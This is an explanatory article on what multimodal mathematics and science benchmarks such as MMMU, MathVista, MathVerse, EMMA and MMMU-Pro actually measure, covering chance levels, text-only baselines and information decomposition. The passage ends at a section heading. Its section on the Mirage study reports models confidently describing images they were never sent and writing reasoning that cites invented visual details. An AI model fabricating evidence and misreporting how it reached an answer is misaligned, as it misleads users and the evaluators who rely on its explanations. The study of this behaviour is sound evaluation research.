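# Do Multimodal Benchmarks in Mathematics and Science Measure Reasoning, Perception or Recall?

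## What MMMU, MathVista, MathVerse and EMMA ask of a model

Multimodal benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that combine text with a figure. Researchers use them to measure how well AI models solve problems in mathematics, science and other academic subjects. The models tested are language models that accept images as well as text and answer in text. OpenAI's GPT-4V, released in 2023, was an early example, and most leading models now accept images. MMMU, MathVista, MathVerse and EMMA are among the best-known of these benchmarks. The best scores on MMMU and MathVista have risen from around 50% to around 90% in three years, and developers often present such results as evidence that their models can reason. But the benchmarks measure only whether an answer is right, and a model can get a right answer by reasoning, by reading it from the figure or by recalling it.

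### How a model takes in an image

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. The network computes on these lists and produces its answer one token at a time. To let the model process images too, developers need a way to convert them into lists of the same form.

Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) describe in *MMMU* how the open models they tested pass a picture to a language model. In LLaVA-1.5, a separate network called the vision encoder divides the picture into small squares, or patches, and computes a list of numbers for each. A connecting layer maps those lists into the language model's word-embedding space, and the language model processes them alongside the words of the question. BLIP-2 uses a small set of trainable queries to extract the part of the encoder's output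 that the language model receives. Fuyu-8B has no separate encoder and projects the patches directly into the embedding space.

In all of these designs, the language model works only from the numbers the image is converted into. If the conversion loses a small label or the point where two lines meet, later reasoning cannot recover it. In 2023, the open models did fairly well on photographs and paintings, which are common in training data, but every model scored very low on geometric shapes, music sheets and chemical structures, with some close to random guessing.

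### From an item to a score

Test designers call one question, with its text, its figure, its answer options if it has any and its correct answer, an item. Most items in these benchmarks are multiple choice, so a model that picks options at random will still get some right. The accuracy it would reach that way is the chance level. For a benchmark of N items, where item i has kᵢ options, it is

chance level = (1/N) × Σ 1/kᵢ

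with a term of zero for each free-form item, where the solver has to write a number or a phrase and random choice achieves nothing. MMMU items mostly have four options and a few are free-form, which puts chance at 22.1% on the 900 questions that researchers use for most comparisons. On MathVista, where nearly half the items are free-form, it is 17.9%.

Guessing also raises scores that are well above chance. A model that can work out 60% of the items and guesses blindly on the rest will score about 70% with four options per item and about 64% with ten. Multiple-choice scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of options.

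The grader must also extract the answer from the model's response, which may run to several paragraphs. For MMMU, Yue and colleagues wrote rules that search the response for an option letter, a number or a concluding phrase. If the rules find nothing valid, the program picks a random option for a multiple-choice item and marks a free-form item wrong. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) instead uses GPT-4, which extracted the answer correctly in more than 99.5% of 200 trial cases. MathVista's grader then converts the extracted answer to the required format, such as an option letter or an integer, and compares it with the key.

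These details can change scores a good deal. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models independently, lists Qwen 3.5 Plus at 22.77%, slightly below chance for a four-option test, and the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash at 81.91%. The low score is more likely due to a fault in the set-up, such as answers that ran past the length limit or that the grader could not parse, than to the model being unable to do the questions.

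The prompt that Vals AI uses tells the model to think step by step and put the letter of its answer on the last line. The steps a model writes before its answer are its chain of thought, and they often help. Yue, Zheng and colleagues found in *MMMU-Pro* (2024) that a chain of thought raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 42.7% to 55.0% on MMMU-Pro, a harder successor to MMMU. The benefit depended heavily on the subject. OpenAI's GPT-4o gained 14.5 points in technology and engineering but only 1.6 in art and design, where the open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B lost 17.

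MMMU and MathVista score only the final answer. Lu and colleagues had human workers check 250 responses from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and about 15% had a correct answer but a partly or completely wrong explanation. In one, Bard found the correct length in a geometry problem but justified it with the law of cosines, when the problem depended on the properties of an isosceles triangle. Accuracy alone can therefore overstate the reasoning a model has displayed, though a faulty explanation does not prove that the model guessed, since what a model writes need not match how it reached the answer.

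### MMMU

MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning) contains 11,550 college-level questions from 30 subjects in six disciplines: art and design, business, science, health and medicine, humanities and social science, and technology and engineering. Yue and colleagues left out law and linguistics because figures in those subjects don't regularly carry useful information. More than 50 university students gathered questions in their own fields from textbooks, exams and online material, and wrote some themselves. The team then removed duplicates from the roughly 13,000 candidates, along with the roughly one-tenth it judged very easy.

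MMMU's questions come with 30 types of image, including charts, maps, medical images, sheet music and chemical structures. About 7% have more than one image, and about 3% have images in the answer options. The text averages 59 words, which is long for a benchmark of this kind. Of the questions, 150 serve as worked examples for models, 900 are for validation, and the remaining 10,500 form the test set. Science and engineering make up half of the test set and were the hardest disciplines for GPT-4V, which scored 41.7% in technology and engineering and 76.3% in humanities and social science.

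Vals AI prints a typical item, a history question that asks for the best explanation of the overall trend in a figure. The options are migration into Central Asia, the spread of pathogens along the Silk Road, Mongol invasions, and famine after crop failures. The question does not say what is rising or falling, or where, so the solver has to get that from the figure and then use some knowledge of history to choose among the causes. But anyone who knows the period can tell from the options alone that the figure probably concerns medieval Eurasia.

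Yue and colleagues intended MMMU to measure perception, knowledge and reasoning. Most items require all three, and the benchmark gives one accuracy score for the three combined.

### MathVista

MathVista is narrower in subject and much more mixed in difficulty. Lu and colleagues assembled its 6,141 items from 28 existing datasets and three new ones. Nine of the existing datasets contain mathematics questions with figures, such as geometry problems and word problems with tables. The other 19 are general collections of questions about images, mostly unrelated to mathematics. The team used simple rules to select 4,949 candidates from these, looking for numeric answers or quantity words. Three annotators then voted on whether each candidate involved mathematical reasoning, and the team capped every source at 400 items, which left 2,739.

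MathVista's three new datasets are meant to fill gaps in the existing ones. IQTest has 228 puzzle figures like those in intelligence tests, FunctionQA has 400 questions about graphs of functions, and PaperQA has 107 questions about figures and tables in research papers from August 2023. Across the benchmark, 55.2% of items are multiple choice. The questions average under 16 words, about a quarter as long as MMMU's, so the figure often has to supply most of the information.

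One typical item shows a small table of the laps a racing driver completed on five days: 53, 53, 53, 55 and 55. The solver must find the mode, which is 53. This requires reading the table correctly and knowing that the mode is the most frequent value, but hardly any further reasoning. Other items are much harder, and some draw on college courses.

The team published answers for only 1,000 items, a subset called testmini, and kept the rest private to prevent them from leaking into training data. The launch scores for both models and people come from testmini.

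### MathVerse and EMMA

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built *MathVerse* because the question text in earlier benchmarks often repeats what the diagram shows, which lets a model answer without using the diagram. Each of its 2,612 high-school-level problems in geometry and functions comes in six versions that divide the information differently between text and diagram. *MathVerse* uses GPT-4 to grade the intermediate steps of a solution as well as its final answer.

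EMMA addresses a related weakness. In *Can MLLMs Reason in Multimodality?*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2025) argued that many items require only a quick reading of the image, and that the remaining reasoning can be done in text. They therefore looked for questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and coding that a model could not answer from the text and a written description of the image. Of EMMA's 2,788 items, 1,796 are new.

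### Scores, then and now

The table gives each benchmark's best score at launch, human baseline and latest score. It uses the four-option form of MMMU-Pro because the highest recent result is on that form.

| Benchmark | Best at launch | Human baseline | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 55.7%, GPT-4V (November 2023) | 76.2% to 88.6% (2023) | 87.0%, Gemini 3 Pro (July 2026) |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 64.7%, GPT-4o (September 2024) | 75.4% to 88.6%, an estimate (2024) | 90.64%, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) |
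| MathVista | 49.9%, GPT-4V (2023) | 60.3% (2023) | 90.7%, Seed2.1 Pro (October 2026) |
| MathVerse | GPT-4V ranked first (2024) | – | 82.4%, MMVistaReason 9B (October 2026) |
| EMMA | 45.75%, OpenAI's o1 (January 2025) | 77.75% (2025) | 72.0%, Seed2.0 Pro (July 2026) |

The human scores for these benchmarks come from very different groups of people. For MMMU, Yue and colleagues recruited 90 college seniors, three for each subject, who answered the 30 validation questions in their own field. They could consult their textbooks but not the internet. The lowest, middle and highest scores were 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6%.

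MathVista's human baseline of 60.3% comes from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They needed a high-school diploma and a good record, had to pass some qualifying examples, and had 20 minutes to answer five questions. The score is a baseline for reasonably careful adults, and we can infer little from it about people trained in mathematics. In 2023, GPT-4V beat these workers on geometry problems, by 50.5% to 48.4%, but was ten points behind them overall.

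EMMA's human baseline is the average score of two experts in each subject on EMMA-mini, a balanced subset of 400 questions. These averages ranged from 64.5% in physics to 86% in chemistry.

Yue and colleagues did not test people on MMMU-Pro but estimated its human baseline from the earlier MMMU results. They reasoned that the questions were essentially the same and that the students had written out their working, which left little room for lucky guesses. Where a student had left no detailed working, they replaced the answer with a random pick from the new, longer list of options. With ten options, this gives 73.0%, 80.8% and 85.4% for the weakest, middle and best experts. The paper uses the same three numbers for a version in which the whole question appears as a screenshot, assuming people would do equally well. Both steps are plausible, but a model that scores two points above the best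 expert on MMMU-Pro has exceeded only an estimate of human performance.

The leading models score at roughly that level. On 1 September 2026, six of them were above 88.6% on the Vals AI leaderboard, led by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Vals AI has since archived the test and no longer runs it on new models, because scores have saturated. The top twelve models are within three points of one another, and the company puts the standard deviation of a score at about one point, so the test can hardly rank them any more. Another independent tester, Artificial Analysis, includes models from late 2026 in its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* leaderboard, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon are tied at 89%.

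Developers' own tables can show quite different scores. *Seed2.1*, ByteDance Seed's page for its current model family, lists GPT-5.5 at 81.2% on MMMU-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 at 74.0%, while Vals AI lists them at 88.27% and 85.55%. ByteDance does not state how many answer options its version had. The gap is about what one would expect if it used ten, since GPT-4o dropped from 64.7% to 54.0% at launch when the options went from four to ten. GPT-5.5 is level with the best human experts on Vals AI's figures but only with the middling ones on ByteDance's.

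The recent results for the other benchmarks come mostly from developers. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), also from ByteDance, provides the MMMU and EMMA figures and reports 89.8% on MathVista for both Seed2.0 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. LLM Reference's *MathVista*, a page that collects published scores, lists the newer Seed2.1 Pro at 90.7%, from ByteDance's own evaluation. The MathVerse figure, from *MMVistaReason* (2026), is for a smaller version of the test called MathVerse-mini. The model that achieved it has only nine billion parameters but beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

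On MMMU the latest score, 87.0%, falls between the middle and the best of the human experts. EMMA is the only benchmark where the best model still scores below the human baseline. The gap there has shrunk from 32 points to about six in a year and a half, though the comparison is loose because ByteDance does not say whether it used the full set or the 400 questions that the experts took. On MathVista the best model is now 30 points above the human baseline. A person who gets the lap-count item right has read the table, remembered what a mode is and counted. A model gets the same mark however it reached the answer, so passing the human baseline leaves open which of these abilities it has shown.

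## Perception, recall and reasoning defined

To work out which abilities a score reflects, we need definitions precise enough to sort real questions. MMMU is meant to measure perception, knowledge and reasoning. These categories are a start, but knowledge and reasoning each cover abilities that a solver can have separately. A solver may know the subject or only remember the question, and may reason in words or about shapes.

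### Six routes to an answer

Suppose a physics question shows a circuit diagram and asks for the current. Perception is reading what the figure shows, in this case the 12 V label beside the battery, the 4 Ω label beside the resistor, and the single loop connecting them. Subject knowledge is the facts and methods that a solver brings to any question in the field, such as Ohm's law (current equals voltage divided by resistance). The answer is 3 amperes.

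A model could also produce "3 amperes" through item recall, because this question or a near copy was in its training data. Item recall is easy to confuse with subject knowledge, since a model acquires both in training and the correct answer looks the same either way. The difference appears when the question changes. With a 6 Ω resistor, a model that applies the law answers 2 amperes, while a model that only remembers the item may still answer 3.

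Reasoning is drawing a conclusion that neither the question nor the figure states. Test designers differ on how much work beyond reading counts as reasoning. Lu and colleagues wrote a rule for the annotators who selected questions for MathVista. A question qualified if the solver had to perform a further operation on its numbers or symbols, or if it called for logical or abstract thinking. It did not qualify if the solver only had to count, read or recognise numbers, or recall facts such as dates. The three trained annotators still disagreed on some questions. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.775, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In EMMA, by contrast, Hao and colleagues treat counting as a reasoning skill when it takes several steps.

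Reasoning on text is inference from words and symbols. If the circuit question states both the voltage and the resistance, the solver can ignore the diagram. Cross-modal reasoning is inference that needs information from both the text and the figure, as when the question states the voltage and only the diagram gives the resistance. Only facts about the problem should count as information here. The text of almost every item also tells the solver what to find, and counting that would make almost every item that needs its figure cross-modal.

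Visual reasoning is inference on spatial content, such as rotating a solid or adding force vectors by eye. Perception identifies what is in a figure, while visual reasoning works out something the figure does not show, such as how the solid would look from behind. Cross-modal reasoning combines facts from different modalities, whatever kind of inference follows. Adding a price in the question to a price on a photographed label is cross-modal but involves little visual reasoning. Choosing which of four drawings shows the same solid from another angle requires visual reasoning, but it is not cross-modal because the drawings contain all the facts needed.

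### Four real items

One MMMU history question asks which group gave the Grange, "represented by the standing figure in the cartoon", its strongest support. The options are Western farmers, urban immigrants, wealthy industrialists and middle-class managers. Because the question identifies the figure, anyone who knows that the Grange was an American farmers' organisation founded in the late 19th century can answer without seeing the cartoon. Yue and colleagues gave only the text to Llama-3-70B, a Meta language model that does not take images, and it described the organisation and chose Western farmers. A correct answer is evidence of subject knowledge or item recall, but not of perception or visual reasoning.

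One MMMU biology item has the instruction "Label the five stages of a bacteriophage infection in the figure", and each option assigns the names of the stages to the letters A to E. A bacteriophage is a virus that attaches to a bacterial cell, penetrates it, makes the parts of new viruses (biosynthesis), assembles them (maturation) and bursts the cell (lysis). Only one of the four options has the stages in this order. Llama-3-70B wrote that it could not see the image, then picked the right option from the standard sequence.

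This is a shortcut, a way to reach the correct answer without using the ability the item is meant to test. It works because the letters in the figure follow the order of the infection. If the letters were placed at random, the sequence alone would no longer single out an option, and the solver would have to recognise each stage in the drawing. Yue and colleagues distinguish questions that have little to do with their image from questions where people need the image but models find clues in the options. The Grange item is of the first kind and the bacteriophage item is of the second, though a biology student in a hurry would probably take the same shortcut.

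MathVista's questions about graphs of functions usually need the image. Hao and colleagues discuss a question about whether a function is even or odd. A function g is even if g(−x) = g(x) for every x, and odd if g(−x) = −g(x) for every x. Only the figure shows which function to test, but it includes the formula, so a solver can copy that and ignore the curve. A copy of MathVista on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models, has a similar question, "Is this an odd function?", with the curve g(x) = 0.5ˣ. The function is not odd, because g(−1) = 2 and −g(1) = −0.5. A solver who answers this way has read a formula, recalled a definition and done a short piece of reasoning on text.

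A solver can also work from the curve. The graph of an odd function looks the same after half a turn about the origin, so a curve that stays above the horizontal axis cannot be the graph of one. A solver who imagines the turn is reasoning visually. Both solvers answer "no", so the grader cannot tell them apart.

In *Can MLLMs Reason/Think in Multimodality?*, the slides for a 2025 conference talk, Hao, Gu and colleagues work through a physics item from EMMA. Three point charges, +Q, −2Q and +3Q, are the same distance apart, and the solver must choose the arrow that best shows the direction of the net force on +Q. Opposite charges attract, so −2Q pulls +Q towards itself. Like charges repel, so +3Q pushes it away. The distances are equal and force is proportional to charge, so the push is one and a half times as strong as the pull.

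None of this gives a direction on the page. To find it, the solver has to locate the other two charges in the figure, draw an arrow towards −2Q and a longer one directly away from +3Q, and add them. If the charges sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the two arrows are 120° apart, and their sum points about 41° from the push, towards the pull. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly stated that like charges repel but got the direction of the push wrong. It had the subject knowledge but failed on the spatial part, and an answer to the Grange question could not reveal that kind of failure.

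### Where the information lies

The information that determines the answer comes from different sources in these items, and information theory can measure how much each source provides. The mutual information between a source X and an answer Y, written I(X; Y), is the amount, in bits, by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. A solver facing four equally likely options has 2 bits of uncertainty, so a source that determines the answer provides 2 bits of information about it.

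*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) applies partial information decomposition to tasks with two sources. Let X₁ be the text, X₂ the figure and Y the answer. The method splits the information that X₁ and X₂ together carry about Y into four parts. Redundancy, R, is the information that both sources contain. The unique parts, U₁ and U₂, are the information that only the text or only the figure contains. Synergy, S, is the information available only by combining the two. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives everyday examples. A smile during an obviously funny joke is redundant with the words, while sarcasm depends on a clash between the words and the expression.

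The parts are tied to measurable quantities by three equations, as set out in *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026):

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

In a simple example, the text and the image both show the result of a fair coin flip, and the answer is that result. The text and the image each carry 1 bit of information about the answer, and together they also carry 1 bit. The text's share, R + U₁, therefore equals the total, R + U₁ + U₂ + S, so U₂ + S = 0. Since no part can be negative, U₂ and S are both zero. The same argument starting from the image gives U₁ = 0, so all of the information is redundant.

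Now suppose the text and the image each contain an independent random bit, and the answer is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A solver who sees only one bit still has a 50% chance of guessing the answer. Each source alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about the answer, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero. Together they determine the answer, so the one bit of information is all synergy.

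| Toy case | Text alone | Image alone | Both | Redundant | Unique to text | Unique to image | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer copies a shared bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer is 1 if the bits differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer is 1 only if both bits are 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row of the table, the equations leave a gap, because there are three of them and four unknowns. If the text had some unique information u, the image would have the same amount, redundancy would be 0.31 − u, synergy would be 0.5 − u, and all three equations would still hold. Liang and colleagues close the gap with a definition from earlier work in information theory. They consider every joint distribution q that preserves how the text relates to the answer and how the image relates to the answer, but lets the pairing of text and image vary.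 Synergy is then the actual total minus the smallest total that any such distribution allows:

S = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − min over q of I_q(X₁, X₂; Y)

For the last row, this gives 0.5 bits of synergy and no unique information, which makes sense because the two bits relate to the answer in the same way. Many exam questions are probably of this mixed kind, where each source rules out some options but it takes both to settle the rest.

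The exclusive-or case is easy to turn into a benchmark item. The text describes a lamp as either on or off, the picture shows a lamp that is on or off, and the solver decides whether they match. Neither the text nor the picture is any use alone, but the task takes only one look and one comparison. An item can therefore need both sources without needing much reasoning. Conversely, a hard proof problem with a decorative figure needs a lot of reasoning but has no synergy.

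*MIBench* (Miao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies its items separately by the source they depend on (image, text or their synergy) and by depth, with three levels labelled recognition, understanding and reasoning. The easiest synergy tasks require a solver to judge whether details in a picture match a description. The hardest text tasks include graduate-level science questions that a solver can answer without any image.

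The same decomposition can describe the four real items, with some care. For a solver who knows the history, the text of the Grange item contains all the information needed. In the bacteriophage item, the options and the figure lead to the same labelling, so they are largely redundant. The odd-function item depends on information found only in the image. The electric force item has synergy if the sizes of the charges appear only in the text. If the figure labels them too, it contains every fact, and the text only sets the task.

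Strictly, though, these quantities describe a population of questions, because a single item has one fixed answer and no uncertainty to reduce. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan et al., 2025), for instance, estimates how far models depend on each source across 23 whole benchmarks. Mutual information also counts everything that can be derived from a source, whether the derivation takes one step or a hundred, so a high synergy score does not by itself show that a benchmark tests difficult reasoning.

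### From a score to an ability

Someone who cites a benchmark score as evidence that a model can reason with figures is relying on an argument along these lines:

1. The model answered a large share of the items correctly, well above chance.
2. It did not recall the answers from copies of the items in its training data.
3. It did not reach them through shortcuts in the wording or the options.
4. Without recall or a shortcut, the items require reasoning with the figure, and not just reading it or knowing a fact.
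5. The items are a fair sample of the problems that the claim is about.
6. So the model can reason with figures on problems of this kind, at roughly the rate that the score indicates.

A leaderboard supports only the claim about accuracy. The bacteriophage item contradicts the assumption that models use no shortcuts, and the Grange item contradicts the assumption that every item requires reasoning with the figure. A few such items would matter little, but a large share would matter a lot. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, of which 60 can be answered from subject knowledge and 40 need visual reasoning. One model gets 58 of the first group and 12 of the second right, while another gets 38 and 32. Both score 70%, but the first has solved 30% of the reasoning items and the second 80%.

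Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is named for. A test can fall short by rewarding something else, as the Grange item rewards knowledge of history, or by leaving out part of what it is supposed to measure. Validity depends on how a score is used, so the same test can be valid for one claim but not for another.

What a question measures also depends on who takes the test. Yue and colleagues chose college exams for MMMU because universities design them to evaluate skilled adults. Students who have one of these abilities tend to have the others. A student who can recite the stages of a bacteriophage infection can almost certainly match them to a drawing, so an examiner loses little by testing one through the other. Llama-3-70B could recite the stages but could not see the drawing. Multimodal models can see it, but how well they read it is separate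 from how much biology they know, so the examiner's assumption about students may not hold for them.

Yue and colleagues argued that an expert-level AI should do well on MMMU, but that doing well is not enough to show expertise, partly because nothing maps a score onto the performance of skilled adults. On that view, a low score is evidence against expertise if the set-up is sound. Treating a high score as evidence of reasoning still requires the other premises.

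### Objections to the definitions

MMMU, like science and history exams, is supposed to test knowledge. The Grange item therefore seems to be a fair history question, and a model that cannot answer it seems to lack something that a historian has. This makes MMMU accuracy reasonable evidence of college-level knowledge, which is worth measuring. The same accuracy does not demonstrate reasoning with images, since a model without vision can earn some of the marks. However, removing the questions that can be answered from knowledge would make MMMU a worse test of expertise, because much of expertise consists of knowing things.

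Defenders of MathVista could also point out that reasoning on text is still reasoning. A solver who copies g(x) = 0.5ˣ from the plot and tests the definition has done some mathematics, however little. Engineers often do the same with a force diagram, writing down the components and adding them algebraically. Even the electric force item can be solved by giving the charges coordinates. If the claim is only that a model can solve problems that come with figures, solving them through symbols should count in full. The narrower claim, that it can reason about spatial content, needs problems whose figures are hard to put into symbols, and a score dominated by readable formulas and tables is weak evidence of how the model does on those.

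The most awkward objection to these definitions is that the line between reading and inferring depends on the solver. Yue and colleagues give the example of a diagram of a finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between states as it reads symbols. By convention, a double circle marks an "accept state", in which the machine accepts its input. GPT-4V detected the double circles but failed to interpret them. A computer scientist perceives an accept state as immediately as a letter, while a beginner has to see two circles, remember the convention and apply it. Yue and colleagues first describe such failures as "domain-specific perceptual errors" and then count them as a lack of knowledge, which is sensible but not the only possible choice.

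One way to separate perception from inference is to fix a reference solver. For example, perception could cover whatever a competent student would write down when asked to describe the figure without solving the problem, and inference would cover everything after that. These definitions can be used to sort benchmark items, and the terms should be read this way when applied to a benchmark. A model may not divide the work in the same place, however. One that has seen thousands of force diagrams may well go straight from the picture to the resultant force.

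A reference solver can also become outdated. Hao and colleagues used 2024 models to filter existing questions for EMMA, and a stronger model given the same text and image descriptions might now answer some of the questions they kept.

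## What a correct answer without the image shows

Treating a benchmark score as evidence of reasoning with figures assumes that models do not use shortcuts. Researchers can easily check part of this assumption by giving a model only the question and answer options and measuring its accuracy, called the text-only baseline. A model that scores well above chance without the image must be getting some answers from the wording, its knowledge of the subject or memory of the item.

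The result depends a lot on how the researcher withholds the image. The researcher can use a language model that takes no images, tell a multimodal model that the image is missing, or leave the image out and say nothing. Some models then decline to answer, and a refusal scores zero, which is worse than a blind guess. In *MULTI* (2024), a benchmark that mixes questions with and without images, GPT-4V and GPT-4o gained 35.6% from having the image on single-image questions, mainly because they tended to abstain without it. The open models gained about 3% on average. Much of that gap may come from how readily each model guesses, rather than how much it relies on images.

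### The filter behind MMMU-Pro

Yue and colleagues used a text-only baseline to choose the questions for MMMU-Pro. They gave the MMMU questions, without images, to four open language models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B, Yi-1.5-34B and Mixtral-8×22B) and required an answer even when a model responded that it needed the image. Each model answered each question ten times, and the team dropped any question that at least three of the four models got right more than five times. They then drew 1,800 questions from those that remained, 60 for each of the 30 subjects.

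Repeating the test and requiring a majority makes the filter less sensitive to lucky guesses. If a model picks afresh among four options each time, it has about a 2% chance of being right at least six times out of ten, and the chance that three of the four models do this on the same item is about 1 in 33,000. Models often repeat the same guess, but even if each model makes one fixed, blind guess per item, three or more of the four will be right only about 5% of the time.

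Passing the filter is much weaker evidence that an item needs the image. An item stays in the benchmark even if two of the four models answer it correctly every time, or if only a more knowledgeable model would notice its clues. The four were good open models in 2024, but much stronger ones have appeared since.

Yue and colleagues found that text-only models could still answer some of the remaining items, often by using hints in the options. They therefore raised the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote the new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed the result in two rounds. The reviewers also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their image, which left 1,730. Random guessing scores 24.9% on the four-option version and 12.8% on the ten-option version, where a few items have fewer than ten options.

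| Model (2024) | MMMU, validation | MMMU-Pro, four options | MMMU-Pro, ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.4% | 55.3% | 39.9% |

The filter lowered these scores by four or five points, and the longer list of options lowered them by another nine to fifteen. If GPT-4o either worked an item out or guessed blindly, its 64.7% with four options implies that it worked out 53% of the items and would have scored about 59% with ten options. It scored 54%, so roughly half of the second drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. The other half probably comes from items where the model could rule out some of the original wrong answers but could not find the right one without the options. GPT-4o mini scored eight points below what the same calculation predicts, so it seems to have relied more on elimination.

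Models can also use the picture to eliminate options. A model that reads a graph roughly may see that the answer is positive and discard two negative options. The lower scores with ten options show that the shorter list had been helping the models, but they don't show whether the help came from the text or from a partial reading of the figure.

### Answers about images that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested newer models without telling them that anything was missing. It uses the word "mirage" for an answer that describes visual details, with no sign of doubt, when the model has received no image. To measure how often this happens, the researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions in 20 categories, each about a picture that does not exist. They sent the questions with no further instructions. GPT-5 then judged the responses, counting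 each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the team added an instruction common in evaluations, to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat products than through the APIs that researchers use.

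The invented details can be very specific. When asked to name the tissue on a histology slide, GPT-5 described filtering units and answered kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 described branching fibres and answered heart muscle. For a chemistry question, Gemini-3-Pro made up a molecule and worked through the four steps of naming it, including the arrangement of its atoms in space. Since the models were given no images, these details can only have come from what is typical of such questions.

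In the benchmark tests, Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions models wrote with an image and without one. The models rarely mentioned using a clue in the options, and instead described an image from which the chosen answer would follow. A chain of thought that cites the slope of a curve is therefore weak evidence that the model looked at the curve, which limits how useful chains of thought are for interpreting scores.

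The team then ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images. The models were Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmarks were MMMU-Pro, two sets of questions about videos (Video-MMMU and Video-MME), and three medical or biological sets (VQA-RAD on radiology, MicroVQA on microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM on clinical questions). The team used the same prompts in both conditions, so it still told the models to answer from the image provided and select exactly one option when there was no image. The prompts also named the dataset, which can raise scores by itself.

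Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the high end. For every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them.

To test how well a model can do without images, the team also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions. On held-out questions it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions. It must have learned regularities in how the benchmark's questions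 and options are written. Those regularities are a flaw in ReXVQA, but the result does not show that the larger models used them.

### Correcting for chance

The ratio of 70% to 80% gives credit for lucky guesses. VQA-RAD consists of yes/no questions, so a coin gets half of them right. If a model scores 70% there with images and flips a coin without them, it keeps 71% of its accuracy while knowing nothing at all. Multiple-choice benchmarks have the same problem to a lesser degree. To correct for it, we can subtract the chance level from both scores:

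share kept above chance = (a₀ − c) / (a₁ − c)

where a₀ is the accuracy without images, a₁ the accuracy with images and c the chance level.

For MMMU-Pro, the correction depends on the version of the test, since chance is about 25% with four options and 13% with ten. Asadi and colleagues describe their version as 1,730 questions with four options each, so the four-option correction applies. They report how many items each of three models answered correctly without images, which makes the calculation possible.

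| Model | Without images | With images | Share kept | Above chance, four options | Above chance, if ten options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 829 of 1,730 (47.9%) | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 858 (49.6%) | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 772 (44.6%) | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

After the correction, GPT-5.1 keeps a little under half of its accuracy without the images, and Gemini-3-Pro keeps about a third. GPT-5.1 scored 23 points above chance without images and gained 28 more with them, while Gemini-3-Pro scored 20 points above chance and gained 36. Only Gemini-2.5-Pro still got more from the text than from the images after the correction, 25 points compared with 18.

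The corrected numbers are still high for a benchmark whose designers had removed the questions that text-only models could answer. If GPT-5.1 either knew an answer or guessed blindly, its score of 47.9% implies that it could answer about 31% of the items without the picture. The models used in the 2024 filter were weaker, and a question could pass even if two of the four answered it correctly. Some MMMU-Pro items may also have entered the training data of later models.

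### Telling the model to guess

The usual way to find questions that do not need their image is to tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out silently. They ran GPT-5.1 both ways on MMMU-Pro, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, changing only whether the prompt included an instruction saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess with reasons. Accuracy was lower with the instruction on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

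From this they infer that models have two ways of working. A model that is told the image is missing seems to reason cautiously from the text, while a model that answers as if the image were there also draws on patterns in the benchmark too subtle for people to spot. If so, filters that use the guessing instruction keep many questions that a model could answer without the image.

An instruction to guess could also simply lead a model to spend less effort and choose a plausible option instead of working through the calculation. The comparison covers one model, and Asadi and colleagues say their account of the mechanism is an inference that needs testing by other methods. Whichever explanation is right, the score under an instruction to guess is a lower estimate of what the model can do without the image, so anyone who wants to know how far a benchmark depends on its pictures should also test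 the model without telling it that the image is missing.

### What B-Clean removes

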